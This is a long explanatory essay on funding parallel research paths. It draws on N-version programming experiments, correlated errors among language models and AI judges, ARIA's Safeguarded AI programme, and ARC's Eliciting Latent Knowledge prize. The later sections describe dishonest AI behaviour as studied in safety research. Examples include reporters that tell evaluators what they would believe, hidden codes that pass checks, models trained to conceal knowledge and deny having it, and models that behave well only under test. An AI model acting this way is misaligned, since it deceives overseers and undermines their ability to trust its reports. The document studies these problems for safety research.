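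Separating the programmers did not prevent shared faults. The two universities were about 3,000 miles apart, yet every shared fault found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. The student with the most experience in this kind of programming made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

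### The argument over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the study's task was too small, its testing was inadequate and its student programmers had followed no rigorous method. They believed a proper development process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to a later UCLA experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

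*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, published about five years after the original results, argues that counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail together. As far as Knight and Leveson could find, the UCLA group had not tested for independence. Their own programs had also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. The later UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left programmers less room to write different programs.

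Their best evidence came from *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, in which NASA's David Eckhardt and colleagues studied 20 other programs from four universities and also found that failures were not independent. John Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to that group, and according to Knight and Leveson, its development method was close to UCLA's.

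Knight and Leveson seem to have made the stronger case about independence. The critics could still be right that careful development reduces the number of shared faults, but neither side had run a controlled comparison of methods. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one application they had tested.

### What the extra programs were still worth

The extra programs did make failures much rarer. The table, calculated from the published counts, compares the actual results with what we would expect if the programs failed independently, averaged over all possible pairs and trios of programs.

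| Arrangement | Failures per million if independent | Actual failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
| Two programs, both wrong | 0.4 | 13 |
| Three programs, at least two wrong | 1.1 | 37 |

Using the majority output of three programs cut failures to about a nineteenth, but it would have cut them to less than a six-hundredth if the programs had failed independently. In the NASA experiment, the average failure rate fell from 0.006 for one program to 0.0002 for three. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) says other experiments also found diverse software more reliable "on average" than a single version. But someone who happened to pick one of Knight and Leveson's six perfect programs would have gained nothing from adding others.

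A research funder is usually closer to the second row than the third. The funder needs one path to work and a way to recognise it, so the effort fails only if every path fails or the tests pick the wrong one. At most eight of the 27 programs ever failed together, so a perfect test would always have found a correct answer among them. In research, the chance of failure is much higher, and researchers are often still trying to develop the tests.

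It is also hard to show in advance that paths are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. A funder with two or three research paths has even less evidence, since each path succeeds or fails only once.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

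Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one. Language models have made it far cheaper, and people are experimenting with it again, according to the software engineering blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026). A funder might ask several models to propose or judge research paths. This helps more if the models make different mistakes.

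*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and those of 349 models to another 12,032. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was 60 percent in the first group and 42 percent in the second. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, the rates would have been 33 and 13 percent.

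Some of this agreement is expected, because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, even to people guessing independently. But models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often than others. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. Choosing the best model from each of several companies may therefore give a funder less variety than it appears to.

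Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a different measure. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the authors subtract the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means the models are no more alike than independent ones. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-choice questions correctly. Independent models with that accuracy would agree about 65 percent of the time, so if these two agree 80 percent of the time, κ is 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

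The paper sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more capable models' mistakes were more alike. Both papers used models from early 2025 or earlier, which are much weaker than today's. The papers' exact percentages may no longer apply, but if the trend has continued, current models share even more of their errors.

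### When AI proposes and judges the paths

Shared errors are especially harmful when one model checks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after they controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model above a more accurate Llama model.

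Kim and colleagues show why this happens. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is checking will mark the wrong answer as correct. Judges in their study therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves. They also underrated more accurate models by marking down correct answers to questions the judges themselves had got wrong.

Suppose a model proposes a wrong answer to a question that the judge would also get wrong half the time. If the judge, when wrong, gives the same wrong answer as the proposer 60 percent of the time, it approves 30 percent of the mistakes. If its wrong answers were instead chosen at random from three wrong options, it would approve 17 percent. A second judge that resembles the first would catch few of the mistakes the first one approved.

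Similar judges may also reject the same good ideas. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. With 20 firms, around 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had picked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so this is not a measure of error. But it does suggest that if one AI reviewer rejects a proposal, the next nineteen may not judge it very independently.

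The same problem could affect the proposals themselves. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses to creative tasks are much more alike than people's. A funder who asks ten models for new approaches could receive ten versions of the same idea. Multiple-choice tests are only indirect evidence about research judgment, but they are good reason for a funder to check some of the models' decisions against experiments, formal proofs or human experts.

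Differences between models can also be useful. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model improved more when the two models made different mistakes before training. Differences in accuracy explained part of this, but a weaker relationship remained after the researchers controlled for them.

### Choosing paths with different assumptions

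The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately, but they shared a specification and some mistaken ideas about geometry and computer arithmetic. The two aircraft engines were physically very different, but both depended on better materials and on the Air Force still wanting the bomber. A funder can list what must be true for each path to work. Any uncertain item that appears on every list could make all the paths fail together.

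Knight and Leveson made a similar suggestion for software. Hardware engineers look for ways several parts could fail together and change their designs to prevent it. Knight and Leveson thought programmers might need equivalent methods instead of relying on chance to make their programs different.

Paths can also be more alike than their names suggest. Refusal training teaches a model not to answer dangerous questions, while unlearning is meant to remove the dangerous knowledge. Researchers had proposed unlearning as a complementary safeguard, but Goel and colleagues cite later work that found its effects similar to those of refusal training. They suggest that funders could compare models after applying each method to see how much two lines of research differ.

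A less promising second path can be the better hedge if it doesn't depend on the same thing as the first. In the earlier common-cause example, a second path raised the chance of success from 0.60 to only 0.72. An independent path would do better if its own chance of success were above 0.3. A funder who backs the two highest-rated proposals could easily miss such a path.

When every available path depends on the same assumption, it makes sense to test that assumption before paying for much else. In October 1956 the Pentagon's assistant secretary for engineering recommended postponing work on the nuclear aircraft's engines and nonessential facilities until researchers had shown that a suitable reactor was feasible. In July 1959 the director of defense research, Herbert York, still complained that most of the money had gone into attempts at early flight, and very little into a reactor that could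 make the aircraft useful.

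## Safeguarded AI: a British programme with rival teams

In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, began a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. It aimed to let people use powerful AI for jobs like balancing a power grid, with a mathematical guarantee of safety. The plan needed several parts that nobody had built. ARIA paid for 22 theory projects to work towards one shared language, and invited teams to compete for a single £18 million award in machine learning. In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had stopped the competition because AI companies would probably develop the same capabilities anyway.

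### A model, a specification and a proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that includes ARIA's plan. David Dalrymple was also the programme's first director. In the paper's framework, a safety guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that model, ideally with a proof that other people can check.

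For an AI system that controls a power grid, the specification might require the chance of a blackout in the next day to stay below one in a million. The world model would predict how the grid responds to each of the system's instructions, and the verifier would prove that those instructions keep the risk below the limit.

The guarantee fails if any component is missing. Without a world model, the verifier can check the instructions, for example that they never run a power station above its rated output, but not whether following them will prevent a blackout. Without a specification, the model predicts what will happen, but nobody has defined which outcomes are unacceptable. Without a verifier, the engineers can only test the system, and they may miss situations that matter. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around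 its safeguards within a day.

The components also have to fit together. The specification can refer only to things the model includes, so a model that tracks only voltages cannot support a rule about hospitals losing power. A more detailed model allows more rules but makes proofs harder to find. The AI system has to fit the other components much less closely. The verifier checks what the system does, so the framework works with any AI system, however its developers trained it and even if nobody understands its inner workings.

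### Several ways to make each component

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues ranked the possible world models and specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against scientists' own | Written instructions that an opaque AI system interprets |
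| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully checked | Handwritten formal rules for a few simple properties |
| 4 | Models proved to agree with the laws of physics | Formal rules that rely on neural networks to recognise human concepts |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that AI drafts and humans check |
| 6 | – | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety |
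| 7 | – | Everything humans might want, in every context |

The verifier also has alternatives if it can't prove that a system always meets the specification. It may be able to prove an upper limit on the probability of failure, or produce an estimate that becomes more accurate with more computation.

These alternatives are only partly rivals, because not all of them achieve the same thing. A few handwritten rules can keep a drone from hitting buildings, but they cannot replace a complete account of what people want. Dalrymple and colleagues call the approaches complementary and expect some systems to combine them, perhaps with a strict model of the system's sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

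Two ways of building a world model are closer to being rivals. One has language models write it as a program that people can read, and the main difficulty is making its predictions accurate. The other learns from data which theories are most probable. Exact calculations usually take too much computing, and many approximate methods can assign high confidence to wrong answers in new situations. Because the two approaches have different weaknesses, each is a fairly good hedge against the other failing, though both need people who can judge whether the resulting model is right.

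### Twenty-two theory projects, one language

The theory projects had to define a language in which humans, and later AI systems, could write world models, specifications, neural network controllers and proofs. The project list on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes the intended output as a single "dissertation-length definition".

Some of the projects overlapped. Two worked with string diagrams, which show processes as boxes joined by wires. A third used Petri nets and a fourth used event structures, which can both describe several things happening at once. These are different ways to represent a changing system, so one might have made another unnecessary. But many projects dealt with separate parts of the language. For example, a Birmingham project on certificates, which are a form of proof, did not compete with one on how to describe the system being certified.

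The researchers were therefore mostly collaborators, with some rivalry over methods. ARIA said it had brought together a wide range of experts, including people who could make the different approaches comparable and practical to compute. It did not describe a contest with one winner. By August 2026, ARIA listed 15 of the projects as active and seven as closed. It did not say why the seven had closed, so they may have finished.

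The odds of success depend heavily on whether the projects were rivals or collaborators. If 22 independent projects were complete rivals, each with a 0.1 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 0.90. If each instead supplied a different essential part and had a 0.9 chance of success, the chance that all of them succeeded would be 0.10. ARIA's arrangement lies in between. If 20 projects were split evenly among the four things the language must describe, and each had a 0.3 chance of solving its part, then each part would have a 0.83 chance of being solved and the whole language a 0.48 chance.

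Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, explains the preference for combining approaches in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. She writes that building the tools around any one existing modelling language would limit their uses, so the programme aims to develop a common foundation that can express all of these languages. She compares this aim to the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, which became the basis for a generation of databases.

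A common language would also solve much of the interface problem, because teams could develop models, specifications and proofs separately and still use them together. But the language would then be a single component with no backup. Ammann says the programme is betting on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things relate and combine. At least nine of the 22 project titles refer to category theory or ideas from it. If those ideas prove too slow to compute with or too hard for engineers to use, many of the projects could disappoint for the same reason.

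A completely separate second language would have been expensive because it would have needed its own software. A 2025 funding notice, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, offered £14.2 million for three to six teams to build the programme's software and user interfaces. Under that year's schedule, the theorists would hand over the language in September 2026 and the software teams would finish about a year later, a few months before the programme was due to end. That left little time to start again if the language did not work.

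### Five proposals for one award

ARIA organised the machine learning work as a competition. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (April 2025), offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to write detailed plans over three and a half months. Each team would have roughly one or two full-time people. One non-profit organisation would then receive £18 million to do all the work.

That organisation would adapt a leading AI model to help experts write world models, reason reliably from those models, check that plans were safe, and train controllers that performed well within the safety limits. ARIA thought these four tasks were too interdependent to tackle separately. It encouraged applicants to list many research directions and expect to drop most of them, so the winner could still have pursued parallel paths internally.

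The first stage gave ARIA more plans to choose from but very little evidence about which would work. Applicants had to measure how well existing tools performed but did not have to build a prototype. The teams were competing with written plans, which the RAND economists had found to be a poor basis for choosing between weapon designs.

ARIA also considered more than technical merit. Its final application allowed up to 10 pages for technical questions and up to 40 for organisational ones. The new AI capabilities could be dangerous in the wrong hands, so ARIA wanted excellent security and a board committed to the public interest. This is a good reason not to fund several organisations through to the end. If each had an independent 0.05 chance of leaking dangerous work, funding two instead of one would raise the chance of at least one leak from 0.05 to 0.0975. The usual formulas for parallel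 paths leave out this risk.

By June 2025 ARIA had funded what it called a handful of teams. Teams it had not funded could also apply for the £18 million award, and every applicant needed outside commitments worth at least another £3.6 million. ARIA had warned from the start that it might choose nobody. It also asked applicants to forecast how their results would improve over two years, accounting for general progress in AI. These forecasts would help show how much the award would add to what AI companies were going to do anyway.

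### When someone else supplies the component

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected. As the 1 October deadline approached, he told two colleagues he would probably select no team. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon "by default". ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they should not stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

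The reasoning is easy to put into numbers. If outsiders have a chance d of supplying a component in time, and a funded team independently has a chance p, paying for the team raises the chance of having the component by

p(1 − d)

With p at 0.6, the team adds 0.48 when d is 0.2, but only 0.06 when d is 0.9.

Suppose the programme needs both AI capabilities and mathematical tools, and the tools have a 0.4 chance of being ready. £18 million could pay for the machine learning team or raise the tools' chance to 0.5. The table gives the chance of having both components.

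| Chance that outsiders supply the AI | No extra money | £18 million for the AI team | £18 million for tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

In this example, the tools are the better investment if the chance that outsiders will supply the AI is above about 0.7. ARIA moved the £18 million to its tools, which makes sense if Dalrymple was confident in his forecast.

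The forecast looks right so far. Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 independently rewrote a 16,000-line set of biology programs, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. Dei Vilkinsons runs HASH, a company that leads some of the programme's research. Vilkinsons writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that the programme no longer considers special training of leading models a prerequisite for using its mathematical tools.

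The change cost ARIA little because it was paying in stages. It had offered only £1 million for the proposals and could keep the other £18 million. The first stage was meant to help ARIA choose a team, but it also gave ARIA time to find out whether it needed a team at all. Unfunded applicants bore some of the cost, because they had to write proposals of 30 to 50 pages at their own expense.

AI models from outside companies do not replace everything the cancelled organisation would have provided. ARIA had wanted strict security and public-interest governance along with the technical work, and it cannot impose those on the companies whose models it now relies on. The organisation was also supposed to approve the requirements for the programme's software and maintain the code afterwards. Ammann's revised thesis still lists long-term maintenance as an open question. A funder that drops a component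 should check what other work its builders were expected to do.

### The programme after the change

Another outside development weakened the programme's original purpose. ARIA had hoped to build support for a "gatekeeper", a system that would let powerful AI act only through verified plans and controllers. The programme was based on the assumption that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available. ARIA later said that progress in AI had shown this assumption to be false, and Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. Missiles had a similar effect on the nuclear bomber, in that better proofs would not have restored demand for a gatekeeper.

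The revised programme uses AI to prove that important software and other systems work correctly. Ammann mainly argues that AI can write software much faster than people can check it. The programme is therefore building tools that let many AI agents search for proofs at once, and a small, trusted program checks what they find.

This works because some proofs are very hard to find but easy to check. For example, an AI agent can prove that a machine will settle into a stable state by finding a quantity that always decreases as the machine runs, much as friction reduces a pendulum's energy. Finding such a quantity may take an enormous search, but checking it is much easier. This suits parallel paths unusually well because each attempt takes few resources, the checker reliably rejects bad proofs, and one good proof is enough. The agents could still all fail if the claim is false or they all overlook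 the same thing.

The first applications are in cybersecurity. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, attackers could not break verified software components during long tests on real systems, including a helicopter. But proving larger programs correct took too much human work, which ARIA hopes AI will reduce.

ARIA originally planned to apply its methods to physical systems. It set aside £5.4 million for a first stage with nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In a second stage, it planned to choose two to four areas and develop full products. It cancelled the second stage but let the first-stage projects finish. In one of these projects, HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

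ARIA is now funding eight new cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Most of the programme's work so far is therefore preparation. According to SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which presents ARIA's side, teams work in eight-week sprints so they can keep adjusting their ambitions. This should make it easier to respond when AI again improves faster than expected.

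The new projects also depend less on each other. A verified security component is useful even if the other seven projects fail, whereas the original plan needed its theory, tools and machine learning to work together. The projects still share the programme's broader assumption that AI can make large proofs practical.

### Modelling the world well enough

The main objection to the three-part plan is that the world may be too complicated to model accurately. If the model is wrong, a controller proved safe in it may still be unsafe in the real world.

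Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of how such errors accumulate. If a model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee that covers n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a controller acts once a minute and ε is one in 10,000, a proof covering one day would give only 0.87 confidence. Raising that to 0.99 would require an ε of about seven in a million, and even then a proof covering a whole year would give only about 0.03. The true chance of safety may be much higher than the proof can establish, because many modelling errors do no harm.

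Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where people know less. For human behaviour, the model can list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. A warehouse robot could then be safe as long as it can stop before reaching someone walking in any direction. But this can be very restrictive. If an AI adviser had to be safe however people might use its advice, it might not be able to say anything useful.

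They also argue that an AI system powerful enough to carry out dangerous plans would need accurate knowledge of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the system might hold that knowledge in a form nobody can check, and it could cause serious damage without predicting all the consequences. They accept that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or clarity, and that a highly accurate one would itself be a form of general AI.

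Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them visible. That is true, and it makes mistakes easier to find, but testing can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in the model. Ammann's plan therefore calls for systems to be monitored while they run, to check whether the world still behaves as the model predicts. In the cybersecurity projects, a separate team also attacks each verified system.

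The specification is difficult because people disagree about what counts as harm, and because whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on facts about the user's life. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs all came from one specification. If a specification is wrong, many independent proofs could confirm the same mistake. Ammann expects this to matter more as proofs become easier to produce, because trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions that humans still have to check.

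The move to cybersecurity makes both problems easier. Engineers can describe exactly what a program does much more easily than what a person will do, and they can often define a security failure precisely. A useful result is therefore more likely, but success with a firewall would be weak evidence that the same approach could make a general-purpose AI assistant safe.

More theory teams would help if existing languages cannot describe a system, or if proofs take too long to compute. They would be most useful working outside category theory, since the current projects rely on it heavily. But they can't supply missing facts, such as whether a new molecule is toxic to human cells, or settle what people should count as harm. A funder worried about the accuracy of world models could instead pay several teams to model the same power grid with different methods, then compare their predictions with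 what the grid does.

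## Eliciting latent knowledge: paying for many answers to one question

An AI system can hold knowledge about the world in a form nobody can read. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, asked how to train such a system to report that knowledge instead of what a human observer would believe. A few weeks later it began offering prizes for answers. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but none solved the problem.

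### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show after any series of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the system chooses actions that lead to videos they like. Some of those actions stop a thief, but others let the thief take the diamond and leave a convincing picture of it in front of the camera, so the video looks the same either way.

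To forecast the video, the predictor must have computed that the thief would block the camera. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on simple robberies that people can follow and label correctly.

Two different reporters would get all the training questions right. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms, while a "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would conclude. Their answers differ only when a plan is too complicated for people to follow, which is when the developers most need the truth. If people mislabel some of the training examples, the human simulator scores higher because it copies their mistakes.

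Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the difference formally. When someone asks about a hidden fact Y, the honest answer is the value y with the highest

P(Y = y | what the AI system observes), by the system's own beliefs

The simulator instead gives the value with the highest

P(Y = y | what the evaluator observes)

Suppose the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. Friedl and colleagues prove that rewarding correct answers then cannot guarantee an honest system, because training that treats equally capable systems alike may produce the simulator. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

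Several other alignment agendas, including debate, need a solution because they rely on AI assistants to help people judge an AI system's work. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if such methods work perfectly, the assistants may not be able to explain everything the predictor has learned. A network that predicts how proteins fold might take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why. ARC wanted a solution that needed only slightly more computation than ordinary training, so it could not rely on training the assistants until they could explain everything the predictor had learned.

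Some more optimistic researchers expected reporters trained on easy questions to answer hard ones honestly too, or hoped that weaker AI systems, which people could still supervise, would solve the problem before it became urgent. Christiano gave about even odds that a solution existed that would work in every case.

### The prize and its rules

ARC tests ideas with a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker defeats the proposal by describing a single possible situation in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. The situation doesn't have to be likely, but it must be consistent, and the reporter must be clearly wrong about a simple fact that the predictor knows.

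The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* sets out the contest rules. To win at least $5,000, a proposal had to survive all the counterexamples ARC had already published. ARC offered $50,000 for an idea it had not considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. It also gave four people a total of $11,000 for earlier proposals, including $5,000 to David Dalrymple, who later directed Safeguarded AI.

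The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, but nobody won $50,000. The awards averaged about $1,400 per proposal submitted. This is very cheap for a parallel path, partly because entrants did the work before any payment and many were paid nothing.

But many of the 197 entries took similar paths. ARC could sort about 90 percent of them into a small number of families according to the counterexamples that defeated them. Most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and it admitted that it had underestimated how much they would converge.

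### How the proposals failed

Many prizewinners wanted to reward the reporter for being useful to another AI system. For example, a second system could try to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. Honest answers should help it more than answers that simulate what people believe.

ARC's first counterexample was a hidden code. The reporter could give the simulator's answers but vary the wording, and the second system could learn what each variation meant. Entrants responded by restricting the wording and checking that the answers were consistent with each other. ARC then described a subtler code, in which the reporter conveys a message by inventing consistent answers about facts the video leaves open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Banning irrelevant questions would not be enough, because once a camera may have been tampered with, the video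 also leaves open much of what happened in the vault.

Another group of proposals limited how much of the predictor's calculation the reporter could use. The predictor can compute that the thief takes the diamond before it computes everything the camera will show. A translator could answer from the calculation up to that point, while a simulator seems to need the whole video.

ARC's 2021 report had already identified a problem with this. Suppose the thief first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and only then decides whether to steal it. The predictor then computes what people will believe before it computes what is true, so the simulator can stop reading the predictor's computation earlier than an honest reporter can.

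Some entrants proposed counting how many of the predictor's internal values the reporter used. Others proposed penalising the reporter if another network could reconstruct the video from those values. Almost the same counterexample defeats both, because knowing what people will believe may take less information than knowing the truth. Developers could instead fix in advance which values the reporter may read, but a predictor might store the same fact in a different place each time. Letting the reporter search for the fact brings back the original problem.

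Sam Marks, who won one of the $20,000 prizes, proposed that the reporter's answers should change gradually. A thief might put a fake picture in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until the picture goes up too quickly for the camera to catch. Very little has changed in the vault, but the simulator suddenly switches from reporting a theft to reporting that the diamond is safe. Developers could penalise such jumps when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

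ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so a small change in the stored sentences should sometimes change an honest reporter's answers sharply.

A single counterexample defeated two other families. One would penalise reporters that are easy to turn into good predictors of human behaviour, and the other would penalise reporters that are easy to adapt to many different predictors. Training could avoid both penalties by producing a scrambled human simulator, which gives the same answers as an ordinary one but is too tangled to reuse.

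Many of the counterexamples also assume that simulating a person can be much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's knowledge. ARC reasons that predictors can keep growing while human understanding grows more slowly, so translation may eventually become the harder task. The table shows five ideas that could fail for this reason.

| Proposal | How a dishonest reporter could pass |
|---|---|
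| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | Use that state as a random number to pick a story that fits the video |
| Penalise reporters that could easily become predictors of people | Simulate a person in a scrambled form |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | Switch to simulation when a predictor acquires a new way of representing the world |
| Hide random parts of the input | Guess what a person would say, allowing for the missing parts |
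| Learn from a series of better and better judges | Imitate a very good judge who can still be fooled |

Because all five proposals rely on this assumption, they could fail from a common cause if simulation really is easier. A funder might therefore learn more by testing the assumption than by collecting a sixth proposal that depends on it.

Some entrants suggested training many reporters and keeping those that agreed with each other. ARC replied that this can help only if some of the reporters are already honest. If training favours human simulators, the simulators will agree with one another and outnumber the rest.

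### Testing on paper

To find worst cases, NASA's contractors had to build rocket engines and set off bombs inside them while they ran, whereas ARC needed only a convincing description of how a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues said they could test many training methods on paper in the time it would take to try one in practice. They could also consider AI systems more capable than any that existed. This mattered to them because a method might stop working soon after AI surpassed people, leaving little time to find another.

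However, a paper test can reject methods that would work. An engine has to withstand disturbances that engineers can produce on a test stand, but ARC's proposals had to work in every situation the breaker could plausibly describe, including some that may never arise.

Suppose a method has a 10 percent chance of working in practice. If the paper test rejects every method that would fail and 95 percent of those that would work, a rejection lowers the chance only to about 9.5 percent. If a physical design starts with the same 10 percent chance, and a physical test rejects every bad design but only 20 percent of good ones, a rejection lowers the chance to about 2 percent. Failing a very strict paper test is therefore a poor reason to abandon a method, although a method that passed would deserve a lot of attention.

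No proposal passed, so the contest could not help anyone choose between workable designs, as NASA's managers wanted their engine tests to do. The counterexamples were more useful as a list of failures to look for in experiments. They also supported ARC's suspicion that better training data would not be enough and that developers would need to reward something about the model's internal structure. The later theorem by Friedl and colleagues also suggests this.

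### What ARC got for its money

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) said that several entries contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to it. It had also wanted the contest to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and two of the early winners now work on related problems. One is Jacob Hilton, who was already an alignment researcher at OpenAI when he entered and is now ARC's vice president of research. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $10,000 for Hilton and another $5,000 for Hilton and Holly Mandel. The other is Marks, who works at the AI company Anthropic, where his research includes finding knowledge that language models conceal.

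The contest may not have changed either career, since people who can win such a prize may be likely to do this kind of work anyway. If it did help ARC recruit Hilton or draw Marks to the subject, that was probably worth more to ARC than most of the proposals. In 2026 ARC described its earlier prizes as "more pedagogical or less central" to its research.

### Finding what a model conceals

Since then, researchers have tested some methods on real language models. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers then tested whether various tools helped an AI auditor guess the secret.

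With the best tools in all the settings, the researchers wrote the opening words of an answer and let the model continue, which often revealed the secret. These tools did better than the methods that examined the model's internal activity. The experiment is a good test of rival methods, because the researchers know the secret and can score every guess. But the secrets were simple facts that people already understood. A human simulator has learned to answer a different question, so starting its answer may not draw out the predictor's latent knowledge.

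Other researchers work directly with a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. A linear probe is a simple tool that computes a weighted sum of those numbers to indicate, for example, whether a statement is true. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which such probes recovered correct answers from models that were giving wrong ones. Translation was evidently quite easy in those models, although many of ARC's counterexamples assume otherwise. It may become harder when models know things that people have no words for.

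*MechELK* (2026) describes a method that finds features inside the model that seem to carry knowledge, intervenes on them to check that they are not coincidental patterns, and uses them to bring out the hidden answer without retraining the model. The method identified hidden knowledge in 78.3 percent of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. That is encouraging, but a developer who does not already know the truth still has to work out which cases the method missed.

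Another approach is to train the model to reveal what it knows. *Split Personality Training* does this by adding a second persona. Because the persona is part of the model, it can use the model's internal states directly instead of through a separate decoder. But if its training rewards only answers that people can check, the persona could become a human simulator.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model on evaluations of varying quality and tells it how good each one is. Developers can then ask the model to satisfy an ideal evaluator, in the hope that it will use knowledge that no real evaluator had. Entrants suggested similar methods in 2022. ARC objected that the model might just learn what evaluators at each level say, and that its answers for an ideal evaluator could be unreliable because it would never have seen one. Researchers can now check this by training a model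 with weaker evaluators and testing it on questions that only better evaluators can answer, though this would not show what happens beyond the best evaluator available.

### Explaining the network instead

ARC has moved to a more ambitious approach. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes ARC's new goal as predicting a network's behaviour from its internal structure at least as well as by running it on random inputs. ARC calls such predictions mechanistic estimates.

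Random testing can easily miss rare disasters. If a model fails on a fraction f of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss the problem is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million tests would miss the failure 99.9 percent of the time. A capable model might also recognise the tests and behave well during them. ARC hopes to estimate the failure rate without waiting for a failure, then train the model to reduce that rate.

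This plan can succeed only if all its required parts do. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists four required parts and an optional fifth. The table shows how far each had progressed by June 2026.

| Part | Progress |
|---|---|
| Estimate behaviour from a network's weights | Works better than sampling for wide, untrained networks, but breaks down as they get deeper |
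| Find the structure that training adds, and use it in the estimate | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
| Handle real-world data | Little work, but the technical questions are clearer |
| Define the behaviour to aim for | The most neglected part, in the researcher's view |
| Detect good results that come about for the wrong reasons (optional) | Mostly on hold, with no precise statement of how it would work |

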